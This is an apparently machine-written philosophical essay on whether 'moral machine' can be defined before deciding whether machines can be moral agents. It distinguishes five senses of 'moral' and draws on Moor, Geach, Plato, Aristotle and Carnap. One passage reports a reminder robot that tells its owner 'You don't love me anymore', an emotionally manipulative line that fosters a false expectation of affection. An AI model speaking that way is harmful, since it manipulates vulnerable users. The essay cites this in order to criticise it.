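# Can "moral machine" be defined before deciding whether machines can be moral agents?

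## The two questions and why their order matters

In its loosest use, "moral machine" means a robot or computer program with moral considerations somewhere in its working, such as a driverless car whose software keeps it off crowded pavements. Whether a machine could also be a moral agent, a being that can itself act rightly or wrongly, looks like a further question, but philosophers and engineers often discuss the two as one. Pär Segerdahl came up against both in a short 2020 post for the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, *What is a moral machine?*

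Segerdahl had been reading an article by the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon about the mistakes that robotics researchers and programmers make when they try to build moral robots without training in ethics. Some are beginners' mistakes, such as supposing that ethics consists of a few famous principles from bioethics, or that a computer could learn morality by analysing enough individual cases. Training cannot resolve another difficulty, because the experts themselves disagree about which moral theory is right. Gordon proposes giving robots a binding list of prohibitions on which the rival theories agree, and some latitude beyond it. Segerdahl found this sensible, but he was puzzled about what the phrase "moral machine" means, which Gordon had not set out to discuss.

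Segerdahl accepts one use of the phrase. Engineers can design a robot car that won't swerve onto a crowded pavement to avoid a collision, and he would call that car ethical in the way that investors call a fund ethical. A fund is called ethical when its managers don't invest in industries such as tobacco or arms. Nobody who uses the label wonders whether the fund has a conscience or, as Segerdahl jokes, whether it might be humorous too.

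Segerdahl is uneasy when philosophers say "moral machine" as if everyone ought to know what it means. He thinks many of them assume that moral theory determines what a moral decision is, much as grammar determines what a grammatical sentence is. On this view, a moral machine is a machine that makes decisions according to an accepted moral theory. Segerdahl leaves open whether machines make decisions in the sense that humans do. He compares the machine philosophers seem to expect to a centaur, part machine and part human, and suspects that the experts' confidence discourages people from admitting they are confused.

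The post offers no argument for its doubt, but the doubt is fairly clearly about whether the car makes choices. People make every choice that earns the fund its label. Engineers choose the car's rules beforehand, but on the road only the car picks the manoeuvre, if "picks" is the right word. Anyone who thinks it is will think the car does something no fund does, and will want to know whether the car can do it rightly or wrongly. Others can still call the car ethical and mean no more by it than investors mean about the fund.

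### Stating the questions

Two questions need separating here:

1. What is a moral machine? That is, what must be true of a machine for it to count as one?
2. Can a machine be a moral agent? That is, could there be a machine that acts rightly or wrongly, so that the rightness or wrongness belongs to what the machine did, and not only to what its makers or users did?

The answer to the first question is a definition, and the answer to the second is yes or no. The word "can" matters in the second question because a person may think that machines could be moral agents without thinking that any of them is one. Semler (2025), for example, holds in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, that AI systems can be moral agents in principle but that existing ones don't meet the conditions.

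The field's vocabulary makes the two questions hard to keep apart. Researchers usually call what they hope to build an "artificial moral agent", but as Semler observes, philosophers and computer scientists use that term in different ways. Some mean a machine that is a moral agent in the full philosophical sense, while others mean one that applies moral standards in situations where something moral is at stake. One of the most cited papers in the field, by the philosopher James Moor, sorts moral agents into four levels, yet *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of systems and methods, criticizes Moor for never actually defining a moral agent. Other writers adopt a special sense on purpose. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) includes a defence of a technical notion of moral agency, framed in the vocabulary of computer science and robotics and intended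 to help people picture "moral machines" and plan their design. Readers of an engineering paper therefore cannot tell from the phrase "artificial moral agent" alone which of the two questions the paper bears on.

### An adult, an infant and a thermostat

Semler's thesis has a simple case that brings out what a moral agent is. Tommy destroys Marvin's house. Did Tommy do something morally wrong? That depends on what Tommy is. If Tommy is a strong gust of wind, Marvin has had bad luck and there is nobody to accuse. If Tommy is an adult human being, the accusation at least makes sense, even if it turns out that Tommy had a good excuse. (Tommy may also be a giraffe, and in the thesis as a whole Tommy is an AI system.)

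Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2011), define moral agents as everything that can in principle be a source of moral action. Moral patients are on the receiving end of such action. Behdadi and Munthe, in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), describe them as beings "capable of being wronged".

An ordinary adult is both a moral agent and a moral patient. She can wrong her neighbour by lying to him, and he can wrong her in the same way. An infant is only a moral patient. Parents who neglect it wrong it, but it does not wrong them by screaming all night. A thermostat is neither. If it sticks and the pipes burst, the householder may have a complaint against the installer or the manufacturer, but not against the thermostat. A visitor who smashes it wrongs its owner at most.

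These verdicts follow ordinary philosophical usage. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, finds that on the traditional conception only adult, rational human beings are moral agents, which excludes young children, animals and inanimate objects. Some of those excluded can still act. Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, points out that a dog performs acts, whereas a tree does not act when it grows leaves. The dog is therefore an agent, though not a moral one. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, classes toddlers the same way because they can act but do not yet have moral concepts. Showing that a machine acts would therefore not show that it is a moral agent.

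The adult, the infant and the thermostat cover three of the four possible combinations of moral agency and moral patiency. The fourth is a moral agent that nobody can wrong, and it has no familiar example. Semler notes that most people never consider this possibility, though there is no immediately obvious reason to rule it out. A machine that acted rightly and wrongly but had no feelings or interests of its own might be an example. Some ethical theories would rule this out by making the two statuses depend on each other, and anyone who holds such a theory cannot decide whether machines are moral agents without also deciding whether they are moral patients. Behdadi and Munthe decline to assume such a link, and the two questions above do not require one, since neither is about whether people can wrong machines.

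The definition of a moral agent used here also leaves open whether every moral agent can be blamed for doing wrong. Himma holds that accountability is part of the meaning of "moral agency", so a being that nobody could properly hold to account would not be a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe report that many participants in the debate about machines instead treat moral agency as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which allows for a being that does wrong and is not to blame for it. Semler calls moral agency a "slippery concept" and lists some of the things philosophers have meant by it: having moral obligations, being open to praise and blame, acting competently in moral matters, and answering to others for what one does. A being could have at least some of these without others, so two people who answer Question 2 differently may have different beings in mind.

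### What the field builds, and what divides it

Machine ethicists study and try to build machines that take moral considerations into account when operating with little or no human direction. Driverless cars, drones and care robots may have to do this. *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report by Fisher, List and colleagues on a seminar of computer scientists and philosophers, identifies two immediate problems: philosophers have to put ethics into a form that a machine can run, and computer scientists and roboticists have to implement it.

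Neither task obviously requires deciding whether the finished machine would be a moral agent. The literature has two main positions on that question. On the standard view, moral agency requires inner capacities such as rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness. On the functionalist view, it consists in certain patterns of behaviour and response, whatever produces them.

The dispute is ongoing. Floridi and Sanders gave the functionalist side its slogan, "mindless morality", in 2004, and Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri were still assessing the idea in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (2026). If we can't define a moral machine until the two sides agree, we may wait a long time.

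### Four answers about order

One question comes before another if nobody could justify an answer to the second without having answered the first, regardless of which one a writer discusses first. This dependence can run in one direction, the other, both or neither, so there are four possible answers about the order of the two questions. Philosophers who think the questions are too entangled or badly put may want to change them.

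- Agency comes first. Nobody can say what a moral machine is before deciding whether machines can be moral agents. The thought behind this is that "moral" ought to mean the same when people apply it to a machine as when they apply it to a person, and a person who could do neither right nor wrong would not be moral in that sense.
- The definition comes first. Nobody can decide whether machines can be moral agents before saying what a moral machine is. Otherwise, the thought goes, two people can watch the same care robot at work, one calling it a moral agent and the other refusing, and have no disagreement except about words.
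- Each question can stand alone. An engineer can define a moral machine by what it has to do, a philosopher can argue about agency, and neither needs the other's result. Semler's thesis uses the name "separatist" for views that treat artificial moral agency as something distinct from moral agency proper. Semler puts Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen among the separatists, because they want systems that behave as if they were moral agents and are not concerned with whether the systems resemble human ones.
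- The questions should change. Some philosophers would revise the two together, and others would put a different question in place of the one about agency. Floridi and Sanders revise: they set new criteria for moral agency, which some computer systems can meet. Behdadi and Munthe replace: they propose to stop asking what the conditions for moral agency are, and to ask instead how far people should include machines in practices, such as holding someone responsible, that normally presuppose it.

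The first two answers are easy to confuse with the truism that nobody can decide whether machines are moral agents without some idea of what "moral agent" means. A defender of any of the four answers can accept that. The disagreement is about whether "moral machine" must be defined before or after deciding whether machines are moral agents. Semler, for example, sets out to clarify what moral agency is and only then asks whether AI systems could have it. This order is sensible, but it isn't the agency-first view, because it doesn't involve defining "moral machine".

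Semler warns that, with so many accounts of moral agency, whether something is a moral agent may become a matter of stipulation, with the answer just reflecting whichever account the speaker has picked. The same could happen with "moral machine". Writers can derive whichever order of the two questions they favour by including agency in the definition or leaving it out, without learning anything about machines.

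The order matters to engineers, regulators and philosophers for different reasons. An engineer specifying a care robot needs to know whether she can state now what would make the robot moral, and test for it, or must wait until a dispute about minds is settled. A regulator (Behdadi and Munthe mention regulators among those who might enforce an allocation of responsibility) needs to know whether certifying a robot as moral would imply that the robot did wrong when it injures a patient, which might help its manufacturer avoid blame. A philosopher needs to know which premises are fair, since a definition of "moral machine" that requires moral agency may assume a disputed theory of agency, while one that omits it may define something other than a moral machine.

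## What "moral" can mean when it is said of a machine

Imagine a care robot that reminds a patient at home to take her blood-pressure tablets every morning. She is an adult of sound mind, and one day she refuses. Missing one dose will probably do her no harm, though missing a week of them might. The robot has to choose between reporting the refusal to her nurse and leaving the matter until the next reminder. ("Choose" here means only that its software produces one result or the other.)

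Her daughter calls the robot a moral machine. She might mean any of five things:

1. The effects sense: the robot does good. Her mother has been healthier since it arrived. The opposite is a harmful machine.
2. The design sense: the robot's makers built it to respect moral constraints. It can't offer a double dose, for instance, or send health records to a stranger. The opposite is an unsafe machine.
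3. The sensitivity sense: the robot itself represents moral considerations, such as the patient's health and her right to refuse, and applies them in settling whether to report. The opposite is an insensitive machine, such as one that reports every refusal automatically.
4. The agency sense: the robot is a moral agent, good or bad, so that reporting could be right or wrong of it. The opposite is a non-moral machine.
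5. The good-agent sense: the robot is a moral agent and a morally good one. The opposite is an immoral machine.

Each sense of "moral" has a different opposite, which helps tell the senses apart. "Light", for example, has at least two meanings, since its opposite is "heavy" for a suitcase and "dark" for a room. Similarly, two people may both deny that the robot is moral but mean different things. A nurse who denies it because the robot reports everything regardless means that it is insensitive, while an engineer who denies it because the robot is only a machine means that it is non-moral.

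A machine can also be moral in one sense and fail in another. A robot that automatically reports every refusal by a patient may be safe without being sensitive to moral considerations. One that weighs the patient's wishes against her health is sensitive to them, but harmful if it gets the weights badly wrong. Even a safely designed robot may do harm if the nurse stops visiting because the robot is there.

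Every machine is either a moral agent or non-moral. But a machine that isn't a morally good agent need not be immoral. A thermostat, for example, is neither morally good nor immoral. Only a moral agent can be immoral, so anyone who seriously calls the robot immoral has already granted it moral agency.

Other divisions are possible. *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006) lists three things that "ethics in robotics" might mean: the ethical systems inside robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. None of the five senses covers the third, because it depends on whether robots are moral patients.

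### Good knives and red cars

People also call the patient's nurse moral, which raises the question of whether the word means the same thing when they say it of the robot. Peter Geach's distinction between two kinds of adjective, in *Good and Evil* (1956), helps answer it.

Geach calls adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "good" attributive. A red car is a thing that is red and is a car. If one person sees that a distant speck is red, and a colour-blind friend with keener eyes sees that it's a car, together they can work out that it's a red car. Nobody could work out that it's a good car by learning separately that it's good and that it's a car. "Big" is also attributive, since every flea is an animal, but a big flea is not a big animal.

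Geach thinks "good" has a single meaning, even though what makes a knife good differs from what makes a stomach good. He compares it with "the square of", which has a single meaning even though the square of 2 is double 2 and the square of 3 is triple 3. The noun determines what "good" requires. A person who doesn't know what hygrometers are for therefore doesn't know what "good hygrometer" means, though he knows how he could find out.

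Geach never says exactly what makes an adjective attributive. Rind and Tillinghast, in *What Is an Attributive Adjective?*, find two tests in his examples. The first is whether certain inferences fail, such as the inference from "big flea" to "big animal". The second is whether the adjective can be used to say anything true or false without a noun, spoken or understood. They prefer the second because Geach's argument about the good car relies on the emptiness of saying that the thing in the distance, whatever it may be, is good, rather than on a failed inference.

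Suppose the daughter hears a voice in the next room apologizing for a broken promise and says that the speaker, whatever it is, is moral. In the agency sense, she has made the definite claim that the speaker is a moral agent. If the nurse then tells her that the speaker is a machine, she can put the two facts together. She might be wrong that the speaker is a moral agent, but she can apply "moral", like "red", without knowing what kind of thing she is describing.

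In the design sense, "moral" works more like "good". A cash machine has to pay out the right sum, and a reminder robot has to keep medical records private. We have to know what a thing is for before we can check whether its design respects the constraints that apply to it. As with the flea, the kind of thing matters, since a robot that is safe for giving reminders may be unsafe for lifting patients out of bed.

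The effects and sensitivity senses depend only partly on the kind of machine. Geach holds that "a good event" means nothing without a context. His example is Caesar's murder, which was bad for a living organism but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him. "Good effects" also needs a context, but its meaning depends more on the people affected than on the kind of machine. For sensitivity, a machine can represent some moral considerations whatever its job, but its job determines which ones it needs. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, point out that a program for keeping military robots within the rules of war could not advise a doctor about privacy.

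The good-agent sense is the most misleading, because "good" here depends on the noun "agent", which the phrase "moral machine" leaves out. A good machine is one that does its job well, and a well-made instrument of torture does that too. (Similarly, Geach points out that calling someone a good burglar doesn't commend him.) However much we know about what a machine is for, we can't infer from that what a good agent would do in its place. Geach admits that even for human beings, getting from "man" to "good man" is much harder than the same step for things like knives.

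"Moral" in "moral machine" is therefore attributive in the design sense but not in the agency sense. This matters to anyone who insists that the word should mean the same for machines as for people. In the design sense, it can have one meaning and still require different things of a robot, a cash machine and an ethical fund. In the agency sense, a machine would have to meet the same requirements as a person to count as a moral agent, whatever those turn out to be.

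### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The best-known classification in machine ethics is James Moor's, and it is still in use: Czyszczoń (2025) examined whether it can serve regulators under the European Union's AI Act. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguishes the following:

- Ethical impact agents have ethical consequences, whether anyone intends them or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So are the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduce the demand for exploited children.
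- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations in their design, typically to do with safety or security. Moor's examples are the devices that warn pilots when the ground is near, and cash machines, which must pay out the right amount.
- Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor finds them only in fiction, for example in Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. He imagines a real one distributing aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina.
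- Full ethical agents also make ethical judgements, but have consciousness, free will and intentionality as well. (Intentionality is the capacity to have thoughts about things.) Normal adult humans are his prime example.

Moor recommends that the field aim for explicit ethical agents, and he thinks it can make progress without settling whether robots could ever be full ethical agents.

The four kinds line up roughly with the first four senses. The robot camel jockeys are moral in the effects sense because they replaced children, whom owners had used because they were small and light (University of Oxford, 2017). The children benefit whether or not their replacements are "the robots that fight for human rights", as one headline called them. Cash machines are moral in the design sense, Asimov's robots in the sensitivity sense and adult humans in the agency sense.

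The match is worse than it looks, partly because Moor uses "ethical" to mean both "morally significant" and "good". By his definition, an ethical impact agent may do harm or good. But he says that a program with the millennium bug, which stores years as two digits and so treats dates after 2000 as earlier than dates in the 1990s, was an ethical impact agent before 2000 and an unethical one afterwards. By his definition, it had ethical consequences throughout. At one point the double meaning forces him to write of "unethical ethical impact agents". His implicit kind has the same problem. He counts a computer that a virus has set to sending spam as an implicit unethical agent, with a built-in vice, although nobody put an ethical consideration into its design.

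None of Moor's kinds of ethical agent corresponds to the good-agent sense. A murderer of sound mind, for example, is still a full ethical agent. Moor names unethical counterparts for his two lower kinds but not for the upper two, where readers might most want them.

Full ethical agency also isn't quite the same as moral agency. Moor's list of consciousness, intentionality and free will comes close to the standard view of what moral agency requires, whereas the agency sense leaves the requirements open. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argues that a robot could be a real moral agent without being a person. Moor treats becoming a person and becoming a full ethical agent as the same thing. If Sullins is right, some robots could be moral in the agency sense without being full ethical agents. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, sees a "huge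 gulf" between explicit and full ethical agents, because full ones would almost certainly need something near human intelligence. On Moor's definition, intelligence wouldn't be enough, because a more intelligent robot might handle more moral considerations, and handle them better, without being conscious or having free will.

### Where the implicit ends and the explicit begins

The distinction that matters most to engineers is between the design sense and the sensitivity sense. Moor draws it loosely. In an earlier version of his article, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), he allows that one machine may belong to several kinds and that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree. He also says that an explicit ethical agent has general principles or will "at least act as if it had" them.

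Formosa and Ryan use the test case of a driverless car that can't avoid a crash. The car counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer because, under its program, this maximizes happiness and maximizing happiness is right. They find the car's ethics crude but count the car as an explicit ethical agent, since it represents a moral standard and applies it to new situations.

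Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, would presumably disagree. They say that a machine that calculates the best outcome from a table of numbers is only implicitly ethical, even if the numbers stand for something moral, because it does not reason independently about ethics. They also object to Moor's method of distinguishing implicit from explicit ethical agents, because it requires inspecting a machine's internal logic, which is often too opaque in complex systems.

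Their alternative depends on what observers can predict and guarantee about a machine's behaviour. A machine is explicitly ethical if observers have a theory of which actions are ethical that predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory, but cannot guarantee that it will always act ethically under that theory. For example, a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase may be explicitly ethical if the best theory of its behaviour predicts that it will avoid pushing toddlers downstairs, but nobody can rule out that it will push one. If engineers prove that it never will, it is implicitly ethical.

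This oddly means that a robot can lose its explicit status when engineers learn more about it, although the robot itself hasn't changed. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues have a reason to accept this, because they are concerned with legal liability. Ordinary product law works for a machine whose makers guarantee its behaviour, but works poorly for one that interprets rules for itself. Formosa and Ryan's criterion seems better for describing what a machine does, though, and the sensitivity sense follows it. The car represents a moral consideration and applies it, though only barely.

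Dyrkolbotn and colleagues hold that a machine can behave unethically and still be explicitly ethical, provided that it actually takes ethical considerations into account. They are more careful here than Moor, whose definition refers to sensitive determinations and reasonable resolutions, which suggests that the machine has to get things right. A machine can be sensitive to ethical considerations and still get things wrong, just as someone can play chess and lose.

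### Whether all four are agents

Moor calls all four kinds agents. A kettle is an ethical impact agent in his scheme because it can burn someone's hand, but Formosa and Ryan think it makes little sense to call it an agent, since it doesn't act in any meaningful way. They reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for the explicit and full kinds. Brey doesn't call artefacts agents at all, and says they have moral roles but not moral agency.

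Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, goes further and argues that only full ethical agents are agents at all. He accepts that there could be moral machines, but says they would have to be full moral agents, not things that model moral behaviour or that people use in morally charged ways. Moor had considered this objection in 2006, along with the separate claim that no machine could ever have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and thought machine ethics could survive both. Asaro would presumably resist a bright line too, because he sees a continuum from amoral robots to fully autonomous moral agents, along which robots might gradually move.

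For the lower kinds, this is mostly a dispute about the word "agent". Moor could call the watch an ethical impact device without changing his point. The explicit kind is harder, because Moor says these machines can be thought of as acting from ethics and "not merely according to ethics", and it's difficult to act from anything without being some sort of agent. Such an agent may still not be a moral agent, just as a dog isn't.

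Geach's essay also helps to explain why writers can use the field's term "artificial moral agent" in such different ways. He noticed that some adjectives cancel the noun they go with. A forged banknote, for example, isn't a banknote. "Artificial" does this in "artificial flowers", which aren't flowers, but not in "artificial light", which is light. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues write "ethical agency" instead of "moral agency" to avoid misunderstanding, because many philosophers associate morality with being a person. But Moor calls his fourth kind "ethical" too, so the change of word doesn't help much unless the writer explains it.

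### What the daughter has committed herself to

The daughter calls the care robot moral. To test whether this commits her to a view about moral agency, we can ask whether a sceptic who is certain that no machine could be a moral agent could agree with her.

In the effects sense he could, because her mother takes her tablets and her blood pressure is down. A pillbox with an alarm might have had the same effect. Criticising a machine in this sense doesn't assume that it is an agent either. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, discuss a robot that reminds an elderly person of a favourite television programme. When its owner, who has guests, tells it to go away, it replies "You don't love me anymore". The guests are delighted, but Anderson and Anderson object that the line leads a vulnerable person to expect a loving relationship that the system can't provide. The sceptic can agree that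 this is harmful without believing that the robot deceived anyone.

The sceptic can agree in the design sense as well. Suppose the makers decided that the robot would report a patient's second refusal in a row but never a first, and that it would tell the patient so in advance. If the rule is bad, the makers chose badly. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues say that a toaster that electrocutes its user has malfunctioned, not attempted murder. The sceptic would likewise say that a robot that failed to send the report had malfunctioned.

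If the daughter calls the robot moral in the agency sense, the sceptic has to disagree. If the robot is a moral agent, then reporting the refusal may betray the patient's trust, or keeping quiet may be neglect, and the wrong would be the robot's own. The daughter needn't think that it chose well, or even that anyone could fairly blame it. If she calls it moral in the good-agent sense, she is still claiming that it is a moral agent, and she is also praising it. She can easily slip into treating the robot as an agent after starting with the effects sense. She may first call it moral because her mother is better, and then, when it reports a refusal that her mother wanted kept private, say that it behaved disgracefully. If she means that literally, she now disagrees with the sceptic, though she has learned nothing new about what the robot is.

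The sensitivity sense is the difficult one. Suppose the robot estimates the danger of the missed dose, gives weight to the patient's refusal and her privacy, and reports only when the danger outweighs them. The sceptic can accept all of this if "gives weight to" describes a calculation. Wallach and Allen call this much functional morality. Moor thinks it is also what counts in doing ethics. He points out that a chess program plays well without consciousness or free will, because it gets the right information and processes it properly. But playing chess well is simply making good moves, and part of the disagreement is whether acting morally is also just a matter of arriving at the right acts. A functionalist may argue that a robot that responds to moral considerations well enough is a moral agent, but that conclusion comes from the functionalist theory rather than the daughter's description.

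But her choice of verb can supply it. If she says that the robot respects her mother's wishes, she may mean only that a refusal makes a report less likely. She may also mean that the robot recognizes a claim her mother has on it and acts for that reason. The sceptic will accept the first meaning but probably reject the second, because a robot that could act for that reason sounds much like a moral agent.

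## What a definition needs to know beforehand

Someone listening to the daughter and the sceptic argue about the care robot might tell them to define their terms. The classic argument for that advice is in Plato's *Meno* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924). Meno asks whether virtue can be taught, and Socrates replies that he can't say because he doesn't know what virtue is. He points out that someone who had no idea who Meno was could not know whether Meno was handsome, rich or noble.

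Meno thinks it is easy to say what virtue is. He says a man's virtue is to manage the affairs of his city, a woman's is to run the house, and children, old men and slaves have virtues of their own. Socrates complains that he was looking for one virtue and has found a swarm. There are many kinds of bee, he says, but they don't differ as bees. He wants to know what all the virtues have in common.

Asking whether engineering could make a machine a moral agent is much like Meno's asking whether teaching could make a person virtuous. If Socrates is right, nobody can know the answer without knowing what moral agency is, and listing several kinds of ethical agent, as Moor does, won't help.

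This doesn't yet establish the definition-first view, because Socrates would ask for a definition of moral agency, not of a moral machine. The two requests are equivalent only if "moral machine" means a machine that is a moral agent. An engineer could fully define a moral machine in the sensitivity sense without learning whether machines can be moral agents. Socrates also assumes that there is a common character to find. Bees may have one, but the five senses of "moral" may have no more in common than the two senses of "light".

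### Knowing without defining

Geach, whose account of "good" and "red" helped to sort out those senses, attacked Socrates' procedure in a 1966 paper on another of Plato's dialogues, the *Euthyphro*. *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* (Wolfsdorf, 2020) quotes the two assumptions Geach found there. One is that someone who knows they are applying a term correctly must be able to give a general criterion for it. The other is that examples are no use for arriving at the term's meaning. Geach called the combination the Socratic fallacy. He says that people "know heaps of things" without being able to define the words they use to express them, and that a set of examples may be more helpful than a formal definition.

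According to Geach, if two people broadly agree about which things a term applies to, they can look for a criterion that fits, and if they agree about the criterion, they can check whether a given example meets it. If they agree about neither, he says, their discussion is futile, because they can't tell whether they mean the same thing by the word.

People who argue about machines meet this condition. They mostly agree that an adult is a moral agent and that an infant and a thermostat are not, so they can look for a criterion that fits those cases. But more than one criterion fits. A defender of the standard view and a functionalist can agree on all three cases and still disagree about a robot that behaves exactly like a conscientious nurse but has no experiences, and the examples they share can't settle which of them is right.

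Some Plato scholars defend Socrates by saying he never held the principle that Geach attributes to him. Euthyphro is prosecuting his father over the death of a hired labourer, and his relatives think this is impious. According to Gerasimos Santas, Gregory Vlastos and John Beversluis, Socrates means that Euthyphro needs a definition of piety to judge a case this controversial, though people can recognize piety in ordinary cases without one. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith similarly think that a definition is necessary for judging in general, as an expert does, but not for knowing a few instances.

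Wolfsdorf rejects these readings. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates is angry with himself for calling parts of speeches beautiful or ugly when he can't say what the beautiful is, and nothing in the text suggests that these were hard cases. Other scholars had collected thirty-two passages in which Socrates seems to claim some ethical knowledge. Wolfsdorf accepts only five as genuine claims, and none comes from a dialogue in which Socrates seeks a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* is more cautious and finds no text that unequivocally commits Socrates to the principle.

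The dispute over how to read Socrates hardly matters for machines, because even the mildest reading supports asking for a definition in controversial cases, and whether a robot can be a moral agent is controversial on any account. Someone who can always tell that a toddler isn't a moral agent can't rely on that skill to judge a robot.

*Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (Prior 1998) argues instead that Socrates does hold the principle and that it is harmless. Plato uses "know" in a demanding sense, in which knowing something requires being able to explain it. Without a general account of courage, nobody knows in this sense that a given act is courageous, but people can still believe it is and use the act as an example. Prior, as quoted by Wolfsdorf, compares this to classification. Someone classifying things starts with likely examples, works out general criteria, and uses them to discard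 the examples that don't belong. She only needs reasonable confidence that some of the examples are genuine.

Burnyeat, in *Examples in epistemology*, agrees that beliefs about examples are enough to begin an inquiry, but he denies that they can settle it, because the examples are as open to question as the definition. In Plato's *Laches*, when someone tells Nicias that his definition of courage leaves out animals that everyone calls courageous, he replies that they are merely bold. Both sides in the debate about machines can dispute examples in the same way. A defender of the standard view can say that a robot that always keeps its patients' secrets is reliable rather than moral, and a functionalist can answer that some nurses could be described the same way. Burnyeat adds that no serious inquirer would dismiss every example like this.

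But Socrates probably asks for more than we need to answer the question about machines. A definition gives conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. To show that no machine can be a moral agent, we need only one necessary condition that no machine could meet. To show that some machine can, we need jointly sufficient conditions that a machine could meet, even if there are other ways of being a moral agent. So someone might know the answer without being able to define moral agency.

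### Goat-stags and thunder

Socrates wants to know what virtue is before asking anything else about it. Aristotle, in *Posterior Analytics*, puts the question of whether a thing exists before the question of what it is. He says that a person who knows what a human being is must also know that human beings exist, because nobody knows the nature of what does not exist. We can know what the word "goat-stag" means, but not what a goat-stag is, since there aren't any. He makes these points while setting out puzzles about what definitions can prove, but he keeps the same order when he begins his own account. There he says that we can't grasp a thing's definable form without grasping that it exists, just as we can't grasp the reason for a fact before we grasp the fact.

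Aristotle goes on to distinguish kinds of definition, including one that states what a name means and another that gives the cause of the thing. His example is thunder. People who know it only as a noise in the clouds know enough to ask what it is. He answers that it is the noise of fire being quenched in the clouds. The physics is wrong, but the order of inquiry is sensible, because people could recognize thunder by ear long before anyone could explain it.

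Philosophers now distinguish a nominal definition, which states what a word means whether or not the word applies to anything, from a real definition, which states what a kind of thing is. Nominal definitions are easy to produce. Aristotle remarks that if a definition were only a set of words with the same meaning as a name, we could give any set of words a name, and even the *Iliad* would be a definition. He also warns that a definition doesn't guarantee that the thing defined can exist.

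Socrates, like Aristotle, may have distinguished between understanding a concept and explaining the thing itself. *Socrates, the ‘What is F-ness?’ Question, and the Priority of Definition* (2022) includes an argument that Socrates used his "What is it?" questions to open two inquiries, one conceptual and one causal.

Anyone can already give a nominal definition of "moral machine" in the agency sense, as a machine that is a moral agent. But if Aristotle is right, nobody can have a real definition until such a machine exists and somebody knows that it does. This requirement is stronger than that of the agency-first view, on which we only have to decide whether machines can be moral agents.

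Aristotle's caution seems too strict for things people make. An architect can say in detail what a house will be before it is built, because she decides what it will be. A robot's designer decides what its circuits will do, but not whether anything the robot does will be right or wrong. The caution therefore still applies to some extent to the "moral agent" half of the definition, though not to the "machine" half.

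Moral machines in the sensitivity sense are more like thunder because, if Formosa and Ryan are right about the car that counts pedestrians, researchers can already build them. Researchers can then examine these machines and ask what they have in common, so a real definition of this sense doesn't have to wait for a decision about moral agency.

The goat-stag also helps explain what bothered Segerdahl in his post for the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics. He compared the moral machine to a centaur, a word everyone understands. In Aristotle's terms, his complaint is that experts who know only what "moral machine" means talk as if they had studied actual moral machines.

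### Making a definition for a purpose

Engineers may not want to choose between a definition that is easy to give and one that nobody can give yet. They could instead make the concept they need, using a method that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described in 1950 and called explication. It consists of replacing an inexact, everyday concept with an exact one. De Benedetto (2023) quotes Carnap's advice to first make the everyday concept as clear as possible with informal explanations and examples, even though nobody can state it exactly. In one of Carnap's examples, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which many people had applied to whales, with a narrower one that excludes them.

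Carnap sets four requirements for the new concept:

- Similarity: it must be close enough to the old one to take its place in the uses that the explicator has in mind.
- Exactness: there must be precise rules for applying it.
- Fruitfulness: it should be more useful than the old one for stating general truths, which is a matter of degree.
- Simplicity: it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

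The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that similarity keeps the explicator on the subject. The other requirements make the replacement worthwhile, though simplicity matters only when choosing between candidates that meet the rest equally well.

We can try this on "moral machine" in the sensitivity sense. Suppose we call a machine moral, relative to a task and a list of considerations, if it detects each consideration on the list and each one, in at least some cases, changes what the machine does in the direction the list gives. For the care robot, the task is deciding whether to report a refusal, and the list might consist of danger to the patient, which counts in favour of reporting, and her wish for privacy, which counts against it.

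The result is fairly close to the everyday concept. A robot that weighs the danger against the patient's wish is moral, while a pillbox with an alarm and a robot that reports every refusal are not. A spiteful robot that reports refusals only when the patient wants them kept private isn't moral either, because her wish changes its behaviour in the wrong direction. A robot that gives her privacy almost no weight still counts as moral, since sensitivity doesn't require good judgement.

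The concept is also fairly exact. A tester can keep the danger the same, vary the patient's wish, and see whether the robot ever changes what it does. The weak point is the word "detects". If a nurse types the level of danger into a form every morning, it isn't clear whether the robot has detected anything, and a proper explication would need a rule for such cases.

The definition does worst on fruitfulness. Engineers could use the concept to compare two reminder robots, or to check whether an update has made one of them less sensitive. But every result is relative to a task and a list, so what they learn about reminding may not hold for lifting patients out of bed. The definition would be simpler if we left the directions off the list, but then the spiteful robot would count as moral, and similarity matters more than simplicity. Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list, and Carnap's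 requirements don't settle that.

Brun (2015) thinks that describing explications as definitions is a confusion. He prefers to describe explication as re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes, and he distinguishes it from making a concept more exact for purely practical reasons. By that distinction, a regulator who wants a label for certifying care robots isn't explicating. She could still use the concept above, and its lack of fruitfulness would matter less to her than to a scientist.

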